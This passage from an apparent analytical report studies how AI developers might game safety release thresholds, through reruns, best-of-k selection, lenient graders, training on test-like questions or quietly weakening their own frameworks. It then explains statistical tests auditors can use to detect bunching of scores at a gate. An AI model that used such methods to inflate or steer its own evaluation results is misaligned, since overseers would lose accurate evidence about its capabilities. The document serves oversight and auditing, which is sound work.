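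A kink can still cause some bunching if the first points are easy to gain and later ones are harder. Suppose the effort per point rises steadily from zero, by 0.25 for each point gained, so that raising a score by *d* points takes 0.125*d*² in total. At the kink, developers then raise their scores by up to 2 points, after which further gains aren't worth the effort. Models less than 2 points short end up at *c* and form a small spike. No gap opens beside it, because models from further down move up and fill the space. At the notch, with the same effort per point, it is worth closing any shortfall of up to 8.9 points.

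Tax records support the distinction. Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, examined American tax returns from 1979 to 1994, averaging slightly more than 100,000 a year. He found clear bunching only at the first kink, where people start to owe tax. He saw none where the tax rate jumps from 15% to 28%, even seven years after the reform that created the jump took effect. The bunched incomes formed a hump rather than a spike, which Saez attributes to taxpayers' imperfect control over what they earn.

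Pakistan's income tax had notches, which were income levels at which the tax rate on a person's whole income rose. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studied the records of everyone who filed a personal return between 2006 and 2008, and found sharp spikes just below the notches and too few taxpayers just above them. In 2008 a reform in effect replaced each notch for wage earners with two kinks. The bunching at the old notches vanished, and there was no statistically significant bunching at the new kinks. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between countries, because it compares the same kind of taxpayer before and after the change.

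Even so, most people didn't respond to the notches. In a range of incomes just above each one, a person could take home more by earning less. Kleven and Waseem estimate that about 90% of the wage earners in these ranges, and 50% to 80% of the self-employed, had not moved below the notch. They attribute much of this to inattention and misunderstanding of the tax.

An AI company is unlikely to overlook its own release gate, but it may face another obstacle that Kleven and Waseem describe, a fixed cost of responding. If a developer incurs a fixed cost *F* before it can move the score at all, the largest shortfall worth fixing drops to (β − *F*)/κ. In the main example, a fixed cost of 4 cuts it from 5 points to 3, and a fixed cost above 10 means that no score moves, so even a strong incentive can leave no trace in the scores.

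### What β and κ contain for an AI developer

The value of passing, β, is what failing would cost the developer. If a release is worth $5 million a week, and failing means four weeks of delay and $10 million of added safeguards, β is $30 million. These figures are invented, but delay and added safeguards are probably the main components.

Competition makes each week of delay more harmful to a developer. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive explained the end of the company's pledge to pause by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to GovAI, the company also argued that falling behind would be bad for safety. A developer that believes this sees delay as harmful to safety as well as to its business, so concern for safety can raise β. *Harmonizing AI Safety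 Thresholds* (2026) describes a related coordination problem, in which one company's precautions achieve less when its rivals don't adopt comparable ones.

At an advisory gate, β is smaller because crossing *c* only raises the probability of approval. If release is worth 10 and crossing *c* raises that probability by 30 percentage points, β is 3. With κ = 2, the largest shortfall worth fixing is 3/2 = 1.5 points.

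The cost κ includes staff time, computing, any damage to the model's other abilities and the risk to the company's reputation. Using a single κ is a simplification, because the cost depends on the method. A new prompt or a more lenient grader costs almost nothing but can shift the score only so far. Another training run is expensive however little it shifts the score, so its cost is mostly fixed. Selecting the best of several variants gains less with each variant added. A developer would use the cheapest method that shifts the score far enough.

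Improving the model until it reaches *c* and then stopping is honest and may also be the easiest method, so the payoff model explains bunching even if nobody cheated.

### Developers that value accuracy or fear exposure

The main objection to the payoff model is that it makes developers look indifferent to whether their scores are accurate. A company might want an accurate score because it doesn't want to release a dangerous model. Its employees might refuse to manipulate a test, or tell a journalist about the manipulation, and an exposed company could lose customers and regulators' trust.

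There is some evidence for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed capability thresholds. These companies ran their own tests and could have stopped testing sooner. But an announcement does a company little harm if its safeguards are ready, and outsiders cannot tell how many companies kept quiet about similar results.

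The payoff model can represent these motives as a higher κ. If the loss of accuracy and the risk of exposure raise κ from 2 per point to 10, the largest shortfall worth fixing falls from 5 points to 1. Fewer scores move, so the gap and the spike shrink but don't disappear. The scores that still move are the easiest to excuse, because a one-point shortfall is within the sampling error of a 1,000-item test.

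The harm from exposure probably has a fixed part too, since a scandal over half a point might be nearly as damaging as one over three points. A 15% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 15. That is more than the 10 the developer would gain by passing, so the developer leaves every score alone. The objection is strongest where outsiders have a real chance of discovering manipulation. If they have almost none, it depends mainly on the developer's own wish for an accurate score.

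### When the developer also wrote the threshold

So far we have assumed that *c* is fixed, but most Western AI companies write their own thresholds and can change them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes these thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification, so companies have room to choose another value.

Let ρ be the cost of revising the rule so that the model passes. A developer whose model falls short can now accept the fail and get 0, move the score and get β − κ(*c* − *R**), or revise the rule and get β − ρ. With β = 10, κ = 2 and ρ = 4, moving the score costs less for shortfalls under 2 points, and revising the rule costs less for larger ones. Revising the rule is worthwhile even for models more than 5 points short, which weren't worth gaming. If ρ is lower than the fixed cost of moving a score, developers only revise the rule, and the histogram stays flat across the old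 threshold, with no gap or spike. One revision can also apply to every later model, which spreads its cost across them.

Developers often revise their rules. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share stayed between 67% and 78% when Zhu left out any one company. Zhu was the only human coder and relied on AI models for the first pass and the checks, but two other AI models that coded a sample also classified most changes as weakenings.

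Scores can't bunch beside a threshold that has no number, and some developers have removed the numbers from theirs. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially from 2020–2024 rates, with a doubling as an example, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". In June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a qualitative criterion without publishing an explanation.

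A developer can also keep the threshold and reduce β by softening the consequences of crossing it. Meta changed the consequence of reaching its "high" risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so in its changelog. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats one of its security standards had to cover, which made that standard easier to meet.

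Zhu did not match the revisions to the scores of particular models and makes no claim about intent. The figures show that revision is common, but not that companies use it as a substitute for gaming. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company may change a commitment because it has learned that the original was poorly calibrated. Outsiders can't easily tell this from a retreat unless the company publishes its reason. Stelling and colleagues add that this ambiguity may matter most when a change comes close to a major release decision.

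A developer that revises its rule can face criticism. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. The law adds a modest burden. As Zhu explains, California requires large developers to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days, and the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to supply a changelog and send the update to regulators within five business days. Neither requires the developer to list every commitment it changed.

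A vague account keeps ρ low. Zhu found that companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The accounts omitted 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings entirely, so most of the difference came from vaguer descriptions of weakenings.

A Chinese provider can't change the national pass rates, so the prediction of bunching applies more directly to its scores than to those of a company that sets its own threshold. When developers set their own thresholds, a smooth distribution of scores could mean that they reported honestly or that they changed the rule instead of manipulating their scores. The dates of rule changes may be more informative than the scores.

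## Statistical tests for bunching at a threshold

When a threshold stays fixed and developers respond to it, the payoff model predicts too few scores just short of *c* and too many just past it. An auditor can look for this pattern with several statistical tests, each of which starts from a null hypothesis about how scores would be distributed if the threshold had no effect. Most then give a p-value, the probability of a pattern at least as lopsided as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The tests differ mainly in their assumptions about honest scores, and an auditor who assumes too much will accuse honest developers. The examples below assume many comparable scores and one fixed threshold, although few of the gates described so far have both.

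### The caliper test

For a caliper test, the auditor picks a width, say two points, and counts the scores within two points of *c* on each side. The null hypothesis is that a score in these two bands is as likely to be in one as in the other, like the toss of a fair coin. If *S* of the *N* scores are on the pass side, the one-sided p-value is the chance of at least *S* heads in *N* tosses:

*p* = [ C(*N*, *S*) + C(*N*, *S*+1) + … + C(*N*, *N*) ] / 2ᴺ

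Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* scores out of *N*. With 7 of 10 scores on the pass side, the sum is (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 0.17. So if scores were equally likely to fall on either side, at least 7 of 10 would land on the pass side about one time in six. With 28 of 40, the same 70% share, *p* is about 0.008. A one-sided test is reasonable because the payoff model predicts the direction in advance.

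Replicability Index's *Publication Bias* credits the caliper test to Gerber and Malhotra, who introduced it in 2008 to study academic journals. Journals tend to prefer statistically significant results, which usually means a test statistic above 1.96. The test compares the number of published results just above 1.96 with the number just below. An excess above can arise because researchers adjusted their analyses or because nonsignificant results went unpublished. An excess of scores just above a release gate's threshold is ambiguous in the same way, because a developer that shelves its failing models without publishing their scores leaves the same imbalance as one that adjusts failing scores until they pass.

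The auditor also has to choose the width, which can change the result. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) applied caliper tests to 80 test statistics from political science articles and got p-values from 3% to 7%, depending on the width. At the usual 5% standard, the test therefore shows bunching at only some of those widths. An auditor who tries several widths and reports only the lowest p-value is doing best-of-*k* selection. It is better to fix the width before looking at the scores, or to report the results for every width tried. The rddensity software, which *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) demonstrates, prints the results for several widths together.

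An auditor can also choose a number of scores instead of a width. Bugni and Canay (2018), in *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics*, take the *q* scores nearest to the threshold and test whether they split between the two sides as fair coin flips would. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six scores, because five would all fall on the same side by chance 6.25% of the time. Their rule increases *q* with the two-thirds power of the sample size, so an auditor with eight times as many scores counts only four times as many near the threshold. As the sample grows, the test becomes more precise, while the scores it uses lie closer to the threshold.

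### How honest scores can fail the caliper test

The fair coin is a good model only if honest scores are about equally common on the two sides of *c*. Suppose that most models pass a gate comfortably, and that their honest scores follow a normal curve centred 10 points past *c* with a standard deviation of 5. The threshold is then in the lower tail, where scores become more common towards the centre. Of the honest scores within two points of *c*, 69% are on the pass side. Honest developers would therefore produce about 28 passes out of 40 in that range, which is the result that gave the auditor a p-value of 0.008.

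Narrowing the bands to half a point reduces the problem by lowering the honest share on the pass side to 55%. But a sample with 40 scores in the two-point bands would have only about nine in the half-point bands, too few to detect anything but extreme bunching. Collecting more scores at the same width makes false alarms more likely, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect the slope. With 400 scores in the half-point bands, more than 60% of honest samples would give a result significant at the 5% level.

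At a threshold that most models fail, the curve slopes the other way. A mirror image of the same curve would put 31% of ungamed scores on the pass side, so developers could move many scores over the threshold before the split reached 50%.

A hump in the distribution near the threshold has the same effect as a slope. Developers often train their models to match a leading competitor, and many companies build on the same open model, so scores can cluster around one value without any gaming. If a regulator sets the threshold *c* at a level that good current models just reach, the cluster will be just on the pass side. An auditor can check for this by repeating the test at scores that have no regulatory consequences, such as 85% and 95% when the threshold is 90%. Similar imbalances there would suggest that the imbalance at 90% comes from the shape of the distribution and not from a response to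 the threshold.

Kudrin's *Research Statement* summarises a more formal treatment from his 2024 paper *Robust Caliper Tests*. The paper shows that the usual caliper test can flag unmanipulated results far too often under some distributions of true effects. It proposes a replacement that compares the observed imbalance with the largest one that any distribution of true effects could produce without manipulation.

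Such a limit exists because random error smooths out the scores. We can measure each score by its distance from *c* in standard errors. If every model had the same true score, the reported scores would follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, whose steepest slope is 0.242. No mixture of true scores can produce a steeper slope. Without gaming, the excess on the pass side for bands of width *b* is therefore at most about 0.242*b*² of all scores, including those outside the bands. The excess is largest when the models' true scores are all about one standard error past the line.

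For 1,000 scores, the limit is an excess of 58 scores when the bands are half a standard error wide, and between two and three when they are a tenth of a standard error wide. An auditor who uses the limit gives up a lot of sensitivity in wide bands to protect against a false accusation. The argument also requires each score to have its own random error, as when each developer draws a separate sample of questions. If all the models answer the same fixed questions, the choice of questions affects their scores together and doesn't smooth the distribution in the same way.

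### Testing for a jump in the density

In the example with 69% of scores on the pass side, the honest curve is steep at *c* but doesn't jump there, so a test that allows for the slope should find nothing wrong. McCrary proposed such a test in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2007; published in a journal in 2008). He designed it for economists who estimate the effect of passing a cutoff, such as an exam pass mark, by comparing people just above it with people just below. That comparison is misleading if people can choose their side.

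The null hypothesis is that the density of scores, meaning the share of all scores per point, is continuous at *c*. McCrary's procedure has two steps. The auditor first draws a histogram with very narrow bars, none of which straddles the line. The auditor then fits a straight line to the tops of the bars on each side separately, giving the most weight to the bars nearest *c*, and extends both lines to *c*. Their heights there are *f*₊ on the upper side and *f*₋ on the lower side. The test uses the difference between their logarithms:

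θ = ln *f*₊ − ln *f*₋

standard error of θ = √( (24/5) · (1/*f*₊ + 1/*f*₋) / (*nh*) )

In the second formula, *n* is the number of scores and *h* is the bandwidth, the maximum distance from *c* at which bars are included. If θ is more than about two standard errors from zero, the auditor rejects continuity at the 5% level.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 scores and uses a bandwidth of 5 points. At *c*, the fitted lines give 50 scores per point on the upper, passing side and 30 per point on the lower side. Then *f*₊ is 0.05, *f*₋ is 0.03, and θ is 0.51. The standard error is 0.23, so θ is 2.3 standard errors from zero, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. With 200 scores in the same proportions, the standard error rises to 0.51 and the same jump is no longer statistically significant. Density tests need a lot of data because they estimate the density on each side of the threshold at the edge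 of that side's data.

McCrary measured the test's false alarm rate on simulated data with no manipulation. With 1,000 scores from a normal curve, the rate was roughly 4% to 7%, close to the intended 5%. With 10,000 scores from a distribution with two humps and the cutoff near the dip between them, it was 5% to 7%. The bandwidth matters more than the width of the bars, which made little difference. If the bandwidth is too narrow, few scores remain, and if it is too wide, a straight line fits badly and the test reports a jump where there is only a curve. McCrary recommends starting from an automatic rule and then looking at the graph. In some simulations, he halved the automatic bandwidth to reduce the bias from the poor fit.

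He also tried the test on American politics. Contested elections to the House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990 showed no jump at the point where the Democratic candidate wins, as one would expect when thousands of people vote in secret. Votes on bills in the House from 1857 to 2004 did show a jump, with strong evidence of too many narrow passages. Members can bargain over votes, and the bills most likely to reach the floor are those that someone expects to pass narrowly, so the jump doesn't mean that anyone falsified a count. Similarly, a jump in AI scores could come from developers choosing which models to submit.

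The most widely used successor is by Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2019), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*. It needs no histogram. The auditor works out, for each score, what share of scores are at or below it, and plots this cumulative share. Where scores are common the plot climbs quickly, so its slope is the density. If the cumulative share rises from 40% to 43% over one point, for example, the density there is 3% of scores per point. The auditor fits a smooth curve, usually a quadratic, to the plot on each side of *c* and compares the two slopes:

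*T* = [ (*n*₊/*n*) *f*₊ − (*n*₋/*n*) *f*₋ ] / standard error

The weights *n*₊/*n* and *n*₋/*n* are the shares of scores on each side, needed because each slope comes from a cumulative plot of one side's scores alone. Under the null hypothesis, *T* is approximately standard normal, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

This version requires the auditor to choose only a bandwidth, which a formula can set from the data, while McCrary's requires two choices. Having fewer settings helps an outside auditor because a developer accused of bunching will ask whether the result depends on the settings chosen. The method also corrects for the bias that comes from fitting a simple curve to a complicated distribution. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), a review of the field, calls it more robust near the cutoff.

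Neither version can rule out every innocent explanation. Bugni and Canay point out that for any sample size there is a smooth density so steep that no test can distinguish it from a jump. For example, a dozen retrained copies of one popular model might all score within a point of each other just past *c*, and a test with a 5-point bandwidth could easily register that narrow hump as a jump. The tests also assume that everyone who moves a score moves it in the same direction. McCrary gives the example of teachers who raise some scores over a line and lower equally many others, which leaves no jump.

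### Tests with few possible scores

A model tested on 45 questions can get only 46 different scores, spaced 2.2 percentage points apart. The density tests rely on the frequency of scores arbitrarily close to *c*, but on this test no score lies between 35 and 36 correct answers. Sales and Hansen (2019), in *Limitless Regression Discontinuity*, make the same objection about a study of college grades recorded in hundredths of a point, where the limits that the theory relies on don't exist. A continuous curve may still be a tolerable approximation for grades that finely spaced, but it usually isn't for a score with only 46 possible values.

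The caliper test can also give false positives when only certain scores are possible. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, or 36 correct out of 45, and an auditor uses 3-point bands. The band from 80% up to 83% contains two possible scores, 36 and 37 correct, while the band from 77% up to 80% contains only one, 35 correct. If all scores are equally common, two-thirds of the results in the two bands will be passes. A test that expects half of them to be passes will then, given enough results, indicate gaming where there is none. To avoid this, the auditor has to use bands that contain equal numbers of possible scores.

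Frandsen (2017) designed a test for this situation in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*. It uses only the counts at the lowest passing score and the scores immediately above and below it. If the counts change in a straight line across these three scores, the middle count is the average of the other two, so it should be one-third of the total whatever the slope. The null hypothesis is therefore that the count at the threshold follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/3, and a slope alone can't cause a false alarm.

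Frequencies may also curve when no one is gaming the threshold. The auditor allows for this with *K*, the largest proportion by which curvature alone could make the frequency at the threshold differ from the average of its neighbours. According to the code for *Tests for Manipulation of Discrete Running Variable*, which implements the test, the probability can then be anywhere from (1 − *K*)/(3 − *K*) to (1 + *K*)/(3 + *K*), and the auditor rejects only if the count is too extreme for every probability in that range.

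Suppose 30 models got 35, 36 or 37 questions right, and 17 of them got exactly 36, the pass mark. An even split would put 10 models at each score.

| Allowed curvature (*K*) | Highest honest share at the pass mark | Chance of 17 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 37.5% | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 0.09 |

The evidence is strong if honest frequencies follow a straight line, but weak if the honest count at the pass mark could be 50% above the average of its neighbours. The right value of *K* can't be determined from the three counts alone, but an auditor could estimate it from other parts of the distribution or from scores on the same test before the gate existed. The test also ignores all but three values, so it largely misses developers who overshoot the pass mark by two or three questions.

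Frandsen applied the test to vote counts in American union elections. He found evidence of manipulation in close contests, in favour of employers when Republicans controlled the federal labour board and in favour of unions otherwise.

In July 2026, Cerqueti and Ventura proposed a different approach in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*. Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers in many real datasets. About 30.1% start with 1, 17.6% with 2, and so on down to 4.6% with 9. Auditors use departures from it to look for invented accounts. Cerqueti and Ventura use the law's nine percentages as a fixed way of dividing up test scores, so that the auditor has fewer choices to make. The scores themselves don't have to follow the law.

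The auditor divides the scores on each side of *c* into nine intervals that follow the Benford proportions, with 30.1% of that side's scores in the interval nearest *c* and 4.6% in the farthest. The auditor then repeats the division inside the nearest interval, moving closer to *c* each time, and stops when there are too few distinct scores to match the proportions well. To compare the two sides, the auditor reflects the interval borders from one side of *c* onto the other and calculates the average absolute difference between the shares of scores in the nine reflected intervals and the Benford proportions. A difference below 0.006 counts as close agreement, up to 0.012 as acceptable and up to 0.015 as marginal. The auditor reports asymmetry if either side exceeds the chosen limit.

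The null hypothesis here is symmetry, which is a much stronger assumption than continuity. A distribution of honest scores that slopes through *c* is asymmetric, so the test can raise the same false alarms as a wide caliper test. Cerqueti and Ventura's simulations included no manipulated scores. They drew scores from a symmetric normal curve and made the comparison uneven by shifting the cutoff when they chose the intervals. The test reported asymmetry on the upper side in 95.3% of samples. This shows that the test responds to uneven intervals, but not how often it would detect manipulation or wrongly flag an honest developer.

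Cerqueti and Ventura's real examples have a similar weakness. Earlier researchers found no jump at the cutoff in data on Turkish local elections and Colombian student aid, but the new test showed asymmetry in both. They present the asymmetry as information that the older tests miss, but the average Turkish score was well below the cutoff, and an ordinary slope in the distribution of scores could explain the result. The method also cannot run with very few distinct scores, and a 45-question test has too few near the cutoff to fill nine intervals on each side. For now, Frandsen's test is the better choice for short AI benchmarks.

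### Measuring the size of the bunching

The excess-mass estimator estimates how many scores moved, which a p-value doesn't measure. It does this by reconstructing the distribution that would have existed without the threshold. The auditor draws a histogram, leaves out a window around *c* where scores may have moved, fits a smooth curve to the remaining bars, and extends the curve through the window. The surplus is the number of scores on the pass side of the window minus the number that the curve predicts. The shortfall is the predicted number on the fail side minus the actual number. The null hypothesis is that both are zero. If developers only moved scores across the threshold, and none withdrew a failing model, the surplus and the shortfall should be equal.

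Dividing the surplus by the number of scores per point expected without gaming gives a rough estimate of β/κ, the largest shortfall worth making up. In the payoff model's example, that is 100/20 = 5 points.

In that example the honest distribution was known. With real scores, the auditor has to estimate it from the curve, and different curves can give very different answers. Suppose *c* is 50 and the auditor leaves out the window from 48 to 52. The three one-point bars below the window contain 17, 21 and 24 scores, and the three above it contain 24, 21 and 17. Inside the window, 46 scores fail and 60 pass.

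| Curve fitted outside the window | Predicted on each side | Surplus of passes | Shortfall of fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 41.3 | 18.7 | −4.7 |
| Quadratic | 53 | 7 | 7 |
| Curve with a bump just past 50 | 46 failing, 60 passing | 0 | 0 |

The straight line is easy to dismiss because it misses the rise towards the middle and predicts too few scores on both sides of *c*. The quadratic goes exactly through all six outside bars, and its surplus equals its shortfall, but this doesn't show that it is the right curve. A curve with a bump inside the window can go through the same six bars and leave no surplus or shortfall. Random variation adds to the uncertainty, since a bar or group of bars with an expected count of 53 typically varies by about 7.

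Blomquist, Newey and colleagues argue that the amount of bunching alone isn't enough to work out how strongly people respond. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert explain in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) that knowing that the underlying distribution is continuous doesn't solve the problem, because any estimate still depends on a further assumption that the economist adds, often without stating it.

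Most studies add the restriction by fitting a polynomial, following a method that Chetty and colleagues published in 2011. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) objects that researchers often acknowledge the problem but make the strongest version of the assumption anyway, and that the method as usually applied is internally inconsistent. It proposes reporting a range instead. In the example, an auditor who assumes only that each of the four bars inside the window would have held between 24 and 30 scores without gaming can conclude that the surplus is between 0 and 12, but not that it is 7.

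Another option is to restrict the shape of the honest distribution. Rosenman and Rajkumar (2019), in *Optimized Partial Identification Bounds for Regression Discontinuity Designs with Manipulation*, favour a method that Diamond and Persson developed for Swedish maths tests. It assumes that the honest distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Normal curves and many other common ones satisfy this, but a distribution with two separate humps doesn't. The method tries many window widths and keeps the one whose curve best predicts bars left out of the fit. Rosenman and Rajkumar acknowledge that without some such assumption, a bumpy honest distribution could explain any bunching. The assumption is questionable for AI scores, because the distribution may well have two humps if the benchmark has been used to test both small and large models.

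Even with a good estimate of the honest distribution, we can estimate only how many scores were moved, not which ones. If the quadratic is right, about 7 of the 60 narrow passes are there because of the threshold.

*Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) studies kinks and finds that when bunching is rare, the usual estimate is often zero even though people do respond. If samples contain half a buncher on average, about 61% of them will contain none. A zero estimate from a few dozen models is therefore poor evidence that developers ignore the gate. The paper also shows that assuming a smooth distribution isn't enough to determine the response at a kink of a given size, so more data alone won't solve the problem.

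The critique applies more to measuring the response than to detecting it. A real jump in the density at *c* is inconsistent with any continuous distribution of honest scores, so a density test can detect bunching without fitting a curve through the window. An auditor who wants to know whether developers respond to a gate should start with the density test, then use the excess-mass estimate for a rough idea of how many do.

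### Pooling scores from several benchmarks

Few single benchmarks will have enough scores near one threshold for any of these tests. An auditor can combine several by replacing each score with its distance from its own threshold in standard errors, counting distances towards the pass side as positive:

*z* = ± (score − *c*) / √( *c*(1 − *c*)/*n* )

In this formula *n* is the number of questions, and the sign is plus when passing scores are above *c* and minus when they are below. The scores in this table are invented, but the thresholds and sample sizes come from China's standard and Magic's policy.

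| Test | Passing scores | Score | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, answers free of the 31 risks (1,000 questions) | at least 90% | 92% | 0.95 points | +2.1 |
| China, questions to refuse (300 questions) | at least 95% | 94% | 1.26 points | −0.8 |
| Magic, LiveCodeBench (1,055 problems) | at most 50% | 48% | 1.54 points | +1.3 |

All three results are now on one scale with the threshold at zero, so the auditor can run a caliper or density test on the whole collection. Researchers who study publication bias do the same when they pool test statistics from different papers and look for bunching around 1.96.

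The formula uses the standard error at *c* rather than at the score itself because using each score's own standard error would spread out the passing scores and hide some of the bunching. On a 300-question test with a threshold of 95%, scores of 98% and 92% are both 3 points from the threshold, but their standard errors are 0.81 and 1.57 points. Dividing each distance by the score's own standard error would put the first at +3.7 and the second at −1.9. Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026), in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, warn of a related problem in their field, where the usual way of standardising results ties each estimate to its standard error.

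Rescaling doesn't remove the gaps between possible scores if the pooled tests have the same length. On a 45-question test with a threshold of 80%, neighbouring scores are always 0.37 standard errors apart. Bands half a standard error wide then contain two possible scores on the pass side and one on the fail side, and adding more such tests doesn't change this. Luskova and colleagues note that honest results can also bunch near a critical value when many studies have similar sample sizes or power. They applied the caliper test to 291 estimates from 42 studies and found no robust sign of bunching. Wider bands gave only weak evidence, which didn't grow steadily with the width.

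Pooling also assumes that a given distance from the threshold, measured in standard errors, means the same thing on every test. This is reasonable if developers mainly exploit luck, because the gain from picking the best of several results is proportional to the standard error, but less so if moving a score takes effort for each point. With a threshold of 50%, a developer willing to move a score by 2 points can cover 1.3 standard errors on a 1,000-question test but only 0.4 on a 100-question test. A band half a standard error wide would therefore include the original scores of all such developers on the short test and fewer than half of them on the long one. An auditor who doesn't know which method developers use could run the bunching test in both standard errors and points.

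Finally, the usual formulas treat the scores as independent, but pooled AI scores often aren't. One company may submit five versions of a model to four benchmarks and contribute 20 scores that all reflect the same training data and retesting policy. In an extreme case, 40 scores come from ten models, and each model's four scores always fall on the same side of the threshold. Then 28 of 40 carries no more information than 7 of 10, and the correct p-value is 0.17 instead of 0.008. The auditor can count each family of models once or use standard errors that allow for correlation among a developer's scores, but either way the effective sample size is closer to the number of developers than to the number of scores.

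## What the tests show when the developer partly controls the score

Only some ways of gaming a gate leave a jump in the density of scores at the threshold. Whether a jump appears depends on how precisely the developer can control its score and whether it acts only after seeing a failing score. The presence of a jump has little to do with how many unsafe models get through.

### Precise control and precise decision

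Ishihara and Sawada distinguish precise control over the score from a precise decision to intervene after a fail. A teacher who can add marks to an exam has precise control. Students who may resit only if they fail make a precise decision, but they don't have precise control, because they may fail again.

Developers in the noise-free payoff model have both powers, so their scores form a spike at the threshold *c* with a gap beside it. Noise spreads out the spike but leaves a sudden drop in the number of scores just below the threshold. Suppose that 20 models have first scores in each one-point band and the threshold is 50. Developers retrain any model that falls up to 5 points short until its expected score is exactly 50, then test it on fresh questions, with a standard error of 1.6 points, and report the result. The 100 retrained models would all score 50 without noise, but their reported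 scores instead follow a normal curve centred on 50, which adds about 25 scores per point just above and just below the threshold. Models that first scored just above 50 keep their scores, so the histogram has about 45 scores per point just above the threshold and 25 just below it. Noise in the new scores can't remove this difference of 20, because developers chose which models to retrain based on their first scores.

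Ishihara and Sawada prove that, under two conditions, the density just past *c* is never lower than the density just short of it, and that the two are equal only if nobody uses precise control or makes a precise decision. The first condition is that the density of latent scores does not itself jump at *c*. The second is the one-sided restriction, under which anyone with precise control uses it to pass, and anyone who makes a precise decision intervenes only after a fail. Developers with neither power may push their scores in any direction.

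The one-sided restriction excludes cases where developers game scores in opposite directions and the effects cancel out. If a coding test had a capability trigger at 50% and customers also treated 50% as a milestone, some developers would nudge their scores below the threshold to avoid added safeguards and others above it to win customers. The histogram could then stay smooth. A general wish for high scores wouldn't offset the downward gaming in this way, because it is no stronger at 50% than at 49%.

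American union elections may break the restriction in practice. Ishihara and Sawada explain that either side can object to how an election was run and sometimes get a new one. Normally the loser objects, and that may be the union or its opponents, so results can disappear from both sides of the 50% line. A gate would work similarly if the developer reran the test after a narrow fail and the regulator reran it after a narrow pass. If the second score always counted, there would be no jump, but there would also be no bias, because the final score would come from a fresh test that neither party had selected.

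Ishihara and Sawada show that a density test can miss manipulation when there is a second cutoff nearby, even if everyone moves scores in the same direction. McCrary had conjectured that the test works well under that condition. Suppose a gate allows full release at 90% and a limited trial at 89%. Developers of weak models might raise their scores to between 89% and 90%, filling the gap left by models that moved past 90%. The density at 90% can then be continuous even though all the manipulation was upward.

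An unofficial cutoff can also shift the jump away from the threshold the auditor tests. If provincial regulators in China expect a refusal rate of 97%, developers have reason to retest a model that scores 96%, and a density test at the published 95% would miss the jump at 97%.

### Harmless in economics, harmful at a gate

Economists use density tests to check whether they can trust causal estimates that compare people just past a cutoff with people just short of it. These comparisons are fair only if people ended up on one side or the other by chance.

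*Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics* (Lee and Lemieux, 2009) illustrates this with two versions of an exam that earns a scholarship for anyone who scores at least 50%. In the easy version, half the questions are trivial, and students fail only through careless mistakes. The abler students know about the scholarship and check their answers to make sure they pass. Everyone who barely fails is therefore a weaker student who didn't know about it, so comparing them with students who barely pass is useless. In the hard version, checking answers can't guarantee a pass. Students who want the scholarship can raise their expected score by working harder, but they can't choose the exact result. Luck still decides who falls on which side near the pass mark, so the comparison is fair.

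Regulators should also worry about score inflation that affects every developer equally. An AI developer could raise its score by training on close copies of the test questions. If every developer gains 3 points this way, the whole histogram of scores moves 3 points and stays smooth. A model that should score 88% gets 91% and passes a gate set at 90%. An economist could still compare models just above and just below 90%, because the inflation is the same on both sides.

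McCrary similarly distinguishes complete manipulation, where a person fully controls the score, from partial manipulation, where chance also plays a part. He considers partial manipulation typically harmless. That is right for causal estimates, but a safety gate depends on the level of the score as well as on the comparison at the threshold. A smooth histogram is evidence that few developers near the threshold chose their side of it, but their scores may still be inaccurate.

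A jump can also matter for one purpose and not the other. In another of McCrary's examples, teachers give bonus points to randomly chosen students who barely failed. The density of scores jumps at the pass mark, but an economist can still estimate the effect of passing because the teachers didn't favour any type of student. At a safety gate, the same jump would be a correct warning, since some models would have passed on points they hadn't earned.

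### Two runs with independent noise

The simplest way for a developer to partly control its score is to rerun the test. A model's true score is the average it would get over many runs. In this example, true scores are evenly spread near *c*, with 20 models per point. Each run uses fresh questions and adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of 1.6 points. If every developer runs the test once and reports the result, the histogram is flat at 20 scores per point. This density is the baseline, set to 1.

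If developers accept a pass but rerun the test after a fail and report the better score, the density just past *c* is 1.5. All the first scores there are reported, which contributes 1. Second scores add 0.5, because a model whose second score is exactly *c* was equally likely to have scored higher or lower the first time, so only half of the models with that second score had failed and needed the rerun.

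Just below *c*, a developer reports a score only if it is higher than the model's other score. That is true of half the first scores at this point and half the second scores, so each group contributes 0.5 to the density, for a total of 1. The density therefore jumps from 1 on the fail side to 1.5 on the pass side.

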